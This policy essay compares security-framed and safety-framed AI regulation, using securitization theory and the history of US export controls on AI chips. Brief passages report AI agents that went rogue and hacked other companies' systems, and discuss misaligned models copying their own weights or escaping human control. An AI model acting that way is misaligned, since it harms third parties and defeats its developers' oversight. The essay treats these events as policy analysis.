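# Why states accept binding AI rules framed as security but resist those framed as safety

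## What counts as binding, as safety and as security

Since about 2022, governments have framed their regulation of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) in terms of either national security or safety. The security framing concerns rival states, theft and attacks, while the safety framing concerns systems that fail or pursue goals their makers never intended. In the United States, the two framings have so far led to very different laws. A company that wants to send advanced AI chips to certain countries needs a license from the Commerce Department, and a person who willfully ships them without one risks up to twenty years in prison. No federal statute lets an official require a US developer to show that its model is safe before releasing it. This contrast underlies the general claim that states accept binding AI rules framed as security and resist those framed as safety.

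The claim is plausible but may be wrong. California has a law on the most advanced models, the European Union has a binding AI Act, and Washington has relaxed several of its own security controls. The contrast in the United States is also more about legal power than daily practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a licensing regime now before Congress would "in effect" formalize what the Trump administration already does. Officials with no statutory power to block a release can still pressure a company, and companies have reasons to comply.

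A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Its weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, written as a power of ten, such as 10²⁶. Legislators use it as a threshold because a developer can estimate it before the model exists, while capability is much harder to estimate in advance. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Loss of control means that a system acts against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop it.

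### Binding rules

A binding rule creates a legal duty, names someone who can enforce it and sets a penalty for breaking it. A public promise that carries no legal penalty of its own is a voluntary commitment, even if a president also signs it.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a finer scale of how binding a rule is, built for treaties and international bodies. It has three dimensions. Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation is the authority of third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. The paper's model of hard law is domestic. An act of Congress that caps emissions of some pollutant scores high on all three dimensions.

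Obligation, precision and delegation are each a matter of degree and can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly not binding. In ranking such combinations, Abbott and colleagues weigh obligation most heavily and precision least. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, shows why precision counts least, since courts have made hard law out of its vague wording.

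They deliberately left enforcement by a coercive sovereign out of their definition because hardly any international institution would pass that test. That reason doesn't apply to domestic AI rules. National governments have fines and prisons, and the dispute is over whether to use them, so the definition here should include a penalty. This excludes some real legal duties, such as a president's instructions to an agency. Stringency is also separate from whether a rule is binding. In one of their examples, drivers who normally go at 50 miles per hour may slow down more for a sign reading "drive slowly" than for a limit of 55.

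The table applies the scale to four instruments, with a column for penalties added. The grades are rough judgments.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Penalty for breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute (Export Controls Act of 2018) | High | Moderate; regulations supply the detail | High | Fines, prison, loss of export rights |
| License condition under that Act | High, for the license holder | Usually high | High | The same |
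| Executive Order 14409, as it bears on AI developers | None | Low, to outsiders | Moderate | None |
| Company pledge (White House accord of September 2026) | None in law | Low at first, higher since December | Low | None of its own |

*§ 4819. Penalties*, part of the Export Controls Act, makes it unlawful to violate the Act or any regulation, order or license issued under it, so a company that breaks a condition of its license can face the same penalties as one that ships without a license. A willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to twenty years in prison. Civil penalties do not require willfulness and include a fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. After notice and an opportunity for a hearing, the Secretary of Commerce can also revoke the license or bar the company from exporting. To enforce these rules,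 the Secretary may subpoena records, seize goods, make arrests and set up companies for undercover investigations.

An executive order can be just as hard if it rests on a statute that lets the president command private parties, as sanctions orders do. The order that bears most directly on frontier models, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, is soft. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, directs agencies to design a "voluntary framework" under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Another clause bars reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. On Abbott and colleagues' list of indicators, an explicit denial of any intent to bind is the lowest grade of obligation.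 The administration had harder tools available and used one the same month, when it sent a compulsory export letter.

The order delegates the decision about which models count as covered to the director of the National Security Agency. But the benchmarking behind that decision is classified, and Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the White House would not publish the framework it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Outsiders therefore have little means of telling whether a company has followed the framework.

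AI executives and Trump signed the accord on September 29. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), the companies would work with independent auditors to assess whether their systems behave as the designers intended, and would try to keep their tools from hacking or accessing other systems "in unintended ways". Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution, in a way". It had no dates until December, when Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported deadlines for the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic). They are to hire an external auditor by December 31 and have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place a month later. These deadlines make the accord more precise, but the pledges remain voluntary and the auditors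 have no deadline for finishing. A company that breaks its pledge might still face a claim for deceiving consumers, but any penalty would come from consumer law rather than the accord.

### Safety, security and the adversary

In ordinary English "safety" and "security" overlap, but they can be distinguished by whether the harm requires an adversary. A safety rule aims to prevent harm that a system may cause through error, misalignment or careless use. A security rule aims to prevent harm that a hostile state, group or person may do with a system or to it. A medical chatbot that gives a wrong dose is a safety problem, and a foreign intelligence service that uses a chatbot to write malware is a security problem. Many rules fall clearly into one category, but several that concern frontier models do not.

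A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Someone who uses one to get instructions for a weapon is an adversary. But people also jailbreak models out of curiosity, and someone who then follows bad medical advice has meant no harm to anyone. Both cases may involve the same weakness in the model, and the same repair may fix both. A duty to test for jailbreaks would serve both security and safety, so one can classify it only by asking which harm the legislators had in mind.

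A rule that makes developers guard their model weights can serve both security and safety. It is on its face a security rule because it protects against theft, and Executive Order 14409 similarly describes intellectual property in general as something to protect from "exploitation and theft by adversaries". Preventing theft also reduces the risk of accidents, because a thief would run the model without the developer's monitoring. Some of the same protections would also hinder a misaligned model that tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer.

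The hardest case is the misaligned model that behaves like a hostile insider, an employee with legitimate access who works against the employer. By September 2026, according to The Straits Times, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had gone rogue and hacked into other companies' systems. For the company that is hacked, this is an intrusion, and the defenses are a security team's usual ones: narrow permissions, logs and a way to cut off access. But the developers did not intend it and no enemy ordered it. The order's section on criminals fits such an event badly, because it tells the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to break into computers, and it is hard to say who that would be when an agent acts against its developer's wishes. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House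 of Representatives, treats the problem as one of safety. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the bill would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

For classifying laws, "adversary" should mean a person or a human organization, not the model itself. Loss of control then counts as a safety harm, even if the countermeasures resemble those used against a spy. Engineers who build controls for models they do not trust often treat the model as an adversary, and this is useful in their work. But if we classified laws that way, every serious alignment failure would become a security harm, and a binding rule on alignment could never count as evidence against the claim that states resist binding rules framed as safety.

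The distinction between safety and security also depends on having a separate word for each. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, as German uses *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad*. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which words appear near each other in official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. In the Chinese texts, *anquan* was the best-connected term and the only one that linked technical words such as "model" and "data" directly to "society" and "governance". It was most closely linked to "stability". "Safety" was most closely linked to "health" in the EU texts, as in product law, and to "robustness" and "reliability" in the American ones.

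Some of these findings are more reliable than others. "Health" is common in the EU texts and often appears near "safety". Guo and Zhang count "robustness" in fifteen overlapping windows of fifteen words each, which is what a single occurrence would produce, so the word seems to occur about once in the whole American collection. By the same arithmetic, "stability" occurs about nine times in the Chinese texts. The finding that one Chinese word means both "safety" and "security" doesn't depend on these counts, because it is a fact about the language. Since the word alone doesn't show which of the two a Chinese rule is about, one has to look at the harm. Even then, some rules are hard to classify. A duty to keep destabilizing content out of a chatbot's answers might be aimed at a foreign agitator, a careless user or a faulty model.

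Guo and Zhang draw a stronger conclusion, that the three governments use the same words but regulate different things, and that coordination fails because they have no common object of regulation. If they are right, comparing the governments' rules would also be suspect, but their conclusion seems too strong. Stolen model weights are the same thing in Beijing and Brussels, and one can ask in any language whether a harm requires an adversary.

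### Framing and content

A rule's framing is how its sponsors present the problem, as distinct from what the rule requires. Suppose a government laboratory tests whether a new model can find and exploit software flaws unaided. One official can justify the test on the grounds that hostile states would use the model for attacks. Another can justify it on the grounds that the model, left running as an agent, might break into a computer system on its own. The test and the passing score could be the same in both cases.

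The administration justified the classified benchmarking of cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409 on security grounds. The order's stated policy is to harden systems against "external threats", and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes it as framing AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector. An institution can also continue under a new label. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, which Carvao (2025) read as a change of emphasis from safety to secure innovation.

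It is sometimes hard to tell whether a rule is framed as safety or as security. The December deadlines cover an internal team at each company to monitor "model safety", but the Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that obtained them, as Stan notes. The sponsors' stated reasons are a better guide to the framing than the office that runs the program. Whether a rule is legally binding is separate from both its framing and its content. Abbott and colleagues point out that a non-binding declaration can have the same substance as a treaty.

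### The claim and what would count against it

The falsifiable version of the claim is that, other things equal, security framing makes a binding AI rule more likely than safety framing does.

The condition "other things equal" is hard to meet, because chip controls and model safety tests differ in more than vocabulary. They fall on different companies, foreign buyers bear part of the cost of chip controls, and Congress had already given the Commerce Department its export control powers in 2018. Any of these differences might explain the American contrast even if framing had no effect. The main theory in which framing does matter is securitization, the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as an existential threat that justifies extraordinary measures.

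Since the claim is about likelihood, a single counterexample would not sink it. These kinds of evidence would weigh against it:

- Binding rules that legislators passed mainly on safety grounds. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, whose implementation Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, examine a year after its passage, is a candidate. So are the EU's AI Act and the model rules of South Korea and China.
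- Measures framed as security that stay voluntary. Executive Order 14409 is one already. It is full of adversaries and threats, and it asks nothing of developers that they cannot refuse.
- Security rules that a government relaxes while the threat it cited persists.
- A federal statute on frontier models, won with safety arguments. Three bills were on the table in early December 2026, all of which, by the account of Hashim and colleagues, would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law.
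- Pairs of proposals with the same content, one in each framing, that fare equally well. This would be the most telling evidence and is the scarcest, because legislators seldom run the experiment.

Even a clear correlation between security framing and acceptance would not show which caused the other. Sponsors choose wording to help a rule pass, and a senator who already has the votes may add language about national security because it has no downside. In that case, the rule's prospects would explain the framing, not the reverse. The most useful cases are those in which the framing changed but the content did not.

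## Securitization theory: how an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization theory is the best-known account of how calling something a security problem changes what a government can do about it. Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan, two scholars of international relations, developed it from the late 1980s onward with colleagues at the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute. A critic named the group the Copenhagen School. The fullest statement of the theory is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde.

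### The Copenhagen account

In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver asked what a speaker does by using the word "security". Most writers on security had asked which threats are real and how to meet them. Wæver treats "security" as what philosophers call a speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something. A person who says "I promise", for example, has made a promise by saying it. A state's representative who applies the word "security" to some development claims "a special right" to stop it by any means necessary. The account doesn't depend on whether the danger is real, so a government can securitize a harmless issue while ignoring a deadly one.

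By 1998 this single act had become a sequence:

1. An actor, usually a political leader, presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something. The thing under threat is the referent object. It is most often the state, but it can also be a nation's identity or all of humanity.
2. The actor argues that the threat is too urgent for ordinary procedures. So far this is only a securitizing move.
3. An audience accepts the argument or rejects it.
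4. If the audience accepts, measures outside normal politics become legitimate. They can include secrecy, military action and the suspension of civil liberties.

McDonald (2008) points out in *Securitization and the Construction of Security* that the audience was a late addition to the theory. In 1995 Wæver wrote that something is a security problem "when the elites declare it to be so", while in the 1998 book a declaration without an audience's consent is only an attempt. President Trump arguably securitized frontier AI under the 1995 definition simply by signing Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, with its language about external threats. Under the later definition he may only have tried, and one has to work out whose acceptance he needed.

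The Copenhagen School also describes "facilitating conditions" that help a move succeed, which McDonald lists as the form of the act, the position of the speaker and the historical resonance of the threat. A defense minister who warns of a rival's new missiles has all three in her favor, since she holds the right office and her listeners remember earlier wars. A computer scientist who warns that a future program may escape control has expertise but no office, and no past catastrophe to point to.

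Wæver notes that environmental damage is mostly unintended, whereas the field of security grew up around contests of will, in which one state tries to force another to submit. He offers this mismatch as a reason why people argue so much over whether unintended threats count as security matters, not as evidence that they are less serious. AI accidents and misalignment raise the same difficulty because they are also unintended. The difficulty doesn't arise with chip exports to China, because the Chinese government is a strategic actor with its own aims. Loss of control falls somewhere between, because people who warn about it often describe a system that pursues its own goals against human resistance, which is close to a contest of wills.

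Wæver wants governments to securitize less. His slogan is "less security, more politics", and his main example is Eastern Europe during the Cold War, where communist regimes could treat almost any demand for change as a threat to the state and suppress it. Western governments that pursued détente tried to reassure those regimes so that they would have fewer excuses for repression. On the environment, Wæver warns that security framing favors state-run solutions, encourages people to think in terms of "us" and "them", and distracts them from their own part in the damage. He leans toward treating the problem as an economic one. According to McDonald, later Copenhagen work gives this preference for less securitization less emphasis but doesn't abandon it. Anyone who shares the preference will see it as partly a drawback that security framing wins assent so quickly, even if the resulting rule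 is useful.

### Persuasion, routine and risk

Thierry Balzacq, a political scientist, shifted attention from the words to the people who hear them. *‘Securitization’ revisited*, a review of the field, describes his contrast between two views of context. On the "internalist" view, which he attributes to the Copenhagen School, a successful security utterance changes the situation by itself. On the "externalist" view, the situation independently influences who can speak credibly and what listeners take the words to mean. For example, Curley and Herington, whose work the review summarizes, found that Vietnam's centralized government persuaded its public of the threat of avian flu with little resistance, while Indonesia's decentralized administration kept frustrating similar attempts by leaders in Jakarta.

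Balzacq also singles out the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers the government to act. Paul Roe's study of Britain and the Iraq war describes how Tony Blair failed to win the moral support of the public in 2003 but obtained a formal mandate from Parliament, which was enough. If Balzacq is right, predicting whether a warning will succeed requires knowing who holds the power to act and what they already believe, as well as what the warning says.

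Didier Bigo and others, often called the Paris School, moved further away from speech. In their account, police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts produce security through daily work, such as profiling travelers and running databases. A society learns what counts as a threat partly through these practices, so no speech has to come first and no audience has to agree. The measures needn't be exceptional either. Basaran found that governments often use quite banal laws to create waiting zones inside airports, even though these zones might seem like exceptions to normal law.

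Bigo also expects security practices to spread. When the same professionals deal with migration, terrorism and drug trafficking, they come to treat them all as security problems and stop seeing them in other ways, such as in terms of inequality. A scholar of this school who read Executive Order 14409 would probably care less about the adversaries in its text than about the clause that lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers.

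*Securitisation and 'riskification'* (Corry, 2012) proposed a separate category for dangers such as climate change. Securitization concerns a direct cause of harm, and the response is to defend the referent object against it. Riskification concerns the conditions that make harm possible, and the response is to manage those conditions over the long term, with precautions and safety margins. Oels (2012) notes that the securitization of climate change failed by the Copenhagen School's criteria, because no extraordinary measures followed. But governments did respond, for example by building international regimes, and riskification describes that response much better than "failure" does.

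A duty to test a model before release, or to report incidents afterward, also looks more like riskification than like emergency action. Such a duty can still be binding. Governments require drug makers and airlines to take precautions, and punish them if they don't, without declaring an emergency. Corry's category therefore predicts a different kind of measure, but not whether it will be binding.

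### Objections to the theory

The audience has been the theory's most problematic concept. The 1998 book says only that the argument must gain enough "resonance" to make emergency measures possible, and Wæver has since conceded that "audience" needs a better definition. Mark Salter distinguishes popular, elite, technocratic and scientific audiences, each with its own expectations. *Agents without agency*, a synthesis of 32 empirical studies, argues for treating the audience as an active participant that helps decide what security means.

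It is also unclear how to tell when an audience has accepted an issue as a matter of security. Nicole Jackson suggested treating a change of policy as the sign. Policy changes are easy to observe, but this test risks circularity, because acceptance inferred from a policy can't then be used to explain that policy. Any argument that chip controls became law because Americans had accepted them as a security matter runs the same risk.

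Scholars also disagree about what counts as an extraordinary measure. American officials issued many warnings about cyber threats in the 1990s and 2000s, yet exceptional measures remained rare. Myriam Dunn Cavelty considers this a failed securitization and attributes the failure to private companies' role in protecting critical infrastructure. The countermeasures ended up as risk management. Her explanation could also apply to frontier AI, which private companies largely control. Johan Eriksson, in his study of Sweden, used a lower threshold and counted an issue as securitized once it was on the political agenda as a security problem. By that standard AI was securitized years ago, but we can infer little about law from securitization defined this way.

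Most scholars hold that Europe has securitized migration, but Christina Boswell found few attempts after September 2001 to link migration with terrorism in public debate, and wrote of an "absence of securitization". *‘Securitization’ revisited* attributes such disagreements to the relative weight each author gives to speech and practice.

The most serious doubt is whether the theory explains events or only redescribes them. The literature consists largely of cases where securitization succeeded, which makes it hard to learn what separates success from failure. McDonald adds that the framework does not address why some threats resonate with a community and others don't. Some scholars recommend process tracing, which means following a decision step by step to see what influenced it, though this would make the theory less simple. Without such work, "the United States securitized AI chips" may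 only mean that it restricted them on national security grounds.

### The chip rule and the extinction statement

Two events show what the theory can and can't explain about AI. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

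| Step | Chip rule, October 2022 | Extinction statement, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | A government department with statutory power | Mostly researchers and company executives |
| Threat | China's military modernization and human rights abuses | Human extinction, by an unspecified route |
| Referent object | US national security | Humanity |
| Audience | Congress, which had delegated the power in 2018 | Unnamed |
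| Measure | License requirement backed by criminal penalties | None named |

The chip rule went through every step, but not quite in the way the Copenhagen School describes. The department didn't claim that the survival of the United States was at stake. It didn't need to persuade an audience that autumn, because Congress had consented in advance. The measure was severe, but it used export licensing, an ordinary instrument that American officials had relied on for decades. The Paris School's focus on officials at work fits this case better than the Copenhagen School's focus on dramatic speech. The Copenhagen account could still apply if the decisive act took place in 2018, or during the Cold War, and the licensing system was a result of that earlier securitization. But the framing of the 2022 rule would then explain much less about why it was binding.

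The extinction statement named a far greater threat but won no mandate, because it contained no request that a particular body could grant or refuse. It did win its audience's moral support, to use Roe's distinction, and that November governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety. Its referent object, humanity, also made a mandate harder to obtain, because humanity has no government that could act on its behalf. Scholars call securitization on behalf of something larger than a state macrosecuritization.

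*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) classifies the statement as a threat-based move that goes beyond conventional risk management. This seems to read more into the sentence than it contains. The sentence uses Corry's vocabulary of "mitigating" a "risk", and it compares AI to pandemics, which governments prepare for largely through ordinary public health agencies. The comparison with nuclear war does support the paper's classification. Perhaps the signatories wanted the problem prioritized rather than handled with emergency powers. Trombetta makes a similar argument about people who called the environment a security issue.

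This comparison can't show that framing made the difference, because the Center for AI Safety would have had no power to fine anyone even if it had warned that Chinese AI threatened America's survival.

The Copenhagen School's theory also doesn't directly explain why security framing would make binding AI rules more likely. It explains how a government frees itself from rules that normally constrain it, whereas a law that constrains companies is usually a product of normal politics. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells make a related point about President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and test results. They note that such requirements are standard in the drug and aviation industries and don't depend on securitization.

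Securitization theory therefore explains binding AI rules only if ordinary politics blocks duties on AI developers and fear of an enemy can overcome that block. This may be true of the US Congress, but it is harder to argue for the European Union, which passed its AI Act through the ordinary legislative procedure.

### Studies of how officials and experts describe AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells analyzed 25 American texts as speech acts. The texts came from government bodies, technical organizations and experts, and two news outlets, CNN and *The New York Times*. They tagged passages with thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. Government texts followed two patterns. One identified an opponent and urged quick action, while the other dealt with diffuse future harms and proposed monitoring and regulation.

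Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's clearest contrast is between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and Biden's 2023 executive order. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codings in the commission's report and 1.60 percent in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34 percent in the report and 20.32 percent in the order. They also counted 696 references to China in the report. They attribute such differences mainly to the institutions, because security bodies describe threats while other parts of the executive branch describe risks. They leave open whether the party in power also matters.

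This pair of documents is weak evidence for the institutional explanation, plausible as it is. A commission on national security will discuss the military, and an order that creates regulatory tasks will discuss regulation. The documents are also four years apart and come from different administrations. Outside government, most of the technical texts were written on behalf of humanity as a whole. "Situational Awareness", a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, was an exception and presented China as a threat to the United States and the "free world". The study identifies securitizing moves but doesn't measure whether any audience accepted them, so it can't show which kind of language leads to binding rules.

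Guo and Zhang, whose January 2026 study of official texts also examined the word "safety", look at what happens after the Copenhagen sequence ends. They assume that the European Union, the United States and China have all securitized AI, and ask how each government's institutions then treat the threat. They look for terms linked to other influential terms, on the theory that these reveal the mechanisms through which a government acts. In the EU texts the leading terms were "conformity assessment" and "notified body", both from product certification. In the Chinese texts they concerned synthetic content and its labeling. In the American texts they were sectors, led by education, employment and finance. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU certifies AI as a product, the United States manages its risks sector by sector and China controls it as part of the social order.

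The European and Chinese results are believable, since both governments do regulate in roughly these ways. The American result is based on very little evidence. "Finance" occurs six times in the whole American collection, and "education" and "employment" sixteen times each, so a few lists of sectors could have produced the pattern. More importantly, "threat", "adversary" and "military" are not among the roughly fifty terms the appendix gives for the American network. Either the collection contains few of the documents in which American officials talk about enemies, such as export rules, or those documents are heavily outnumbered by other texts. In either case, the American network doesn't support the assumption that the United States has securitized AI, and it is weak evidence about the country's security rules.

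Jinghan Zeng's *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) argues that the central government presented AI as a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. Some American advisers have used security arguments in a similar way. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to launch a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. An audience convinced that a rival is a threat may conclude that its own developers should go faster, and securitization theory gives no reason to expect that it will restrict them instead.

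## Export controls on AI chips: how they became law and how they were relaxed

The controls on AI chips are the most prominent binding rules on advanced AI in the United States, and officials have always justified them on national security grounds, so they are the best single case for the claim that security framing leads to binding rules. But since 2022 the Commerce Department has dropped a worldwide version of the controls two days before companies had to comply, reversed itself twice on one chip in 2025, and allowed much more powerful chips to be sold to China in January 2026. By November 2026 it was tightening the controls again.

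### The Act of 2018

Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, which President Trump signed on August 13, 2018. Its main part is the Export Controls Act, which contains the fines and prison terms described earlier. The 2018 Act gave export controls a permanent legal basis. The previous statute had lapsed, and for most of the time since 1994 presidents had kept the controls going by declaring national emergencies. The Act lets the Commerce Department list goods, software and technology and forbid anyone to export them without a license. This authority is broad enough to cover AI chips, although Congress didn't vote on them that year.

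Section 1762 of the 2018 Act also exempts export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for making rules and its usual grounds for court review. Under that law, a federal agency normally publishes a proposal, invites comments, responds to them and waits at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. Companies can then challenge the rule in court as arbitrary. Because of the exemption, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, can write a rule and put it into force the same day.

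### The 2022 threshold and the chips designed around it

The Bureau of Industry and Security released *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) on October 7 as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered comments. The limits on chips applied from October 21, and the comment period ran until December 12. The bureau could have used the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies, which requires public comment, but it chose not to, citing an "urgent need" to counter China's actions. It argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens. Officials would review most license applications under a presumption of denial, which meant refusing them by default.

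A chip needed a license for China if it met two conditions. It had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and it had to score at least 4,800 on this measure:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The bits per operation are the length of the numbers the chip works with. Chips do more operations per second on shorter numbers, and the multiplication roughly cancels that advantage. In the bureau's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits. Nvidia's A100, introduced in 2020, performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Its score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, and its links to other chips run at exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so it needed a license.

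Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, soon offered Chinese customers a version of its A100 called the A800. It had the same score of 4,992 but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no license. Nvidia also slowed the links on its next chip, the H100, and sold that version as the H800. Slower links hamper training, where thousands of chips must constantly share results, but engineers can partly work around the problem.

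A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) removed the condition on data exchange. It renamed the score "total processing performance" (TPP) and added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimeters. Without a limit on density, a company could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the limit. From November 17, 2023, a chip made for data centers needed a license for China if it had either

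- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 5.92 or more.

The bureau also created a lower band, which started at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Exporters could ship chips in this band to China if they notified the bureau and it raised no objection within 25 days.

Nvidia responded with the H20. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, which is 32 points below the lower band. It uses the same piece of silicon as the H100, about 814 square millimeters, so its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9. That is also below the 3.2 threshold, so Nvidia could sell the chip in China without even notifying the bureau.

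| Chip | TPP | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | License needed | License needed |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | Free, because of slower links | License needed |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | Not yet on sale | Free |
| H200 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | Not yet on sale | License needed |

TPP understates what the H20 can do. The chip reads from its memory at about 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100, and memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed when a company runs a trained model for its users. Any single measure would miss some capability like this, and a chipmaker with a large market at stake had a strong incentive to find it.

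Forty-three commenters responded to the 2022 rule, but the controls had been in force for months by the time the bureau read their comments. It answered them in the 2023 rule. Several had wanted the bureau to consult industry before publishing, or to give companies more time. The bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and components. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would replace American products. The comments led the bureau to change some details, such as simplifying the calculation and replacing a catch-all clause with a list of product categories.

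### The worldwide rule that nobody had to obey

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes worldwide license requirements for advanced chips and new controls on the weights of closed AI models, those whose developers don't publish them. The weight controls applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This was the closest a federal agency had come to a binding rule on frontier models themselves, though it restricted only where the weights could go and didn't require anyone to test a model. The rule took effect on January 13, but most of its requirements applied only from May 15, which was also the last day for comments.

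On May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Industry and allied governments had protested, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The administration promised a replacement but left the old text in the regulations for another eighteen months.

This caused trouble because the AI Diffusion Rule had also moved some older requirements to a new place in the regulations. Holland & Knight (2026) report that companies asked whether one of them, the 2023 license requirement for foreign branches and subsidiaries of Chinese companies, still applied. The uncertainty lasted a year, and violating the requirement could bring a prison term. In guidance dated May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters to keep applying for licenses but allowed data centers acting in good faith to keep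 using chips they already had.

### The reversals on the H20 and H200

The H20 was legal to sell to China without a license until April 2025, when the department told Nvidia in an "is informed" letter that it would need one. Such a letter imposes a license requirement on one company without a public rule, and the usual penalties apply. Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on inventory and commitments. In July the company said the government had promised to grant the licenses, and in August Trump confirmed a deal under which Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from Chinese sales of the chip. The public had no opportunity to comment on either the restriction or its reversal.

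A related control lasted even less time. On September 30, 2025, the bureau extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business that they own at least half of. Less than six weeks later, it suspended the extension for a year from November 10 (Federal Register, 2025) as part of a trade truce with China.

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that the United States would receive 25 percent of the proceeds, a payment Trump called a tariff. The word may matter because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. JD Supra (2026) dates the rule implementing the policy to January 15, 2026.

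With a TPP of 15,824, the H200 is more than three times over the 2023 limit and almost seven times as powerful as the H20 by the same measure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) left that limit in place but changed how officials treat applications. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, case-by-case review replaced the presumption of denial. The ceiling sits just above AMD's MI325X, which scores about 20,900. Exporters have to meet several conditions:

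- Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States.
- Chinese orders may not delay American ones.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment.
- The Chinese buyer must screen its customers, including those who use the chips remotely.

The bureau published this as a final rule that took effect the same day without a comment period, citing the exemption in the 2018 Act.

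In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also gave the United Arab Emirates more favorable export treatment, again by final rule.

| Step | Decision and procedure | Public comment |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on chips for China, October 2022 | Interim final rule | Mostly after it took effect |
| New thresholds, October 2023 | Interim final rule | Open for a month after it took effect |
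| AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Interim final rule | Until the day compliance was due |
| Diffusion rule dropped, May 2025 | Announcement | None |
| H20 stopped, April 2025 | Letter to Nvidia | None |
| H20 reopened, July and August 2025 | Promise of licenses, then a deal with the president | None |
| H200 opened, January 2026 | Final rule | None |
| Remote access, November 2026 | Interim final rule | 60 days, after it took effect |

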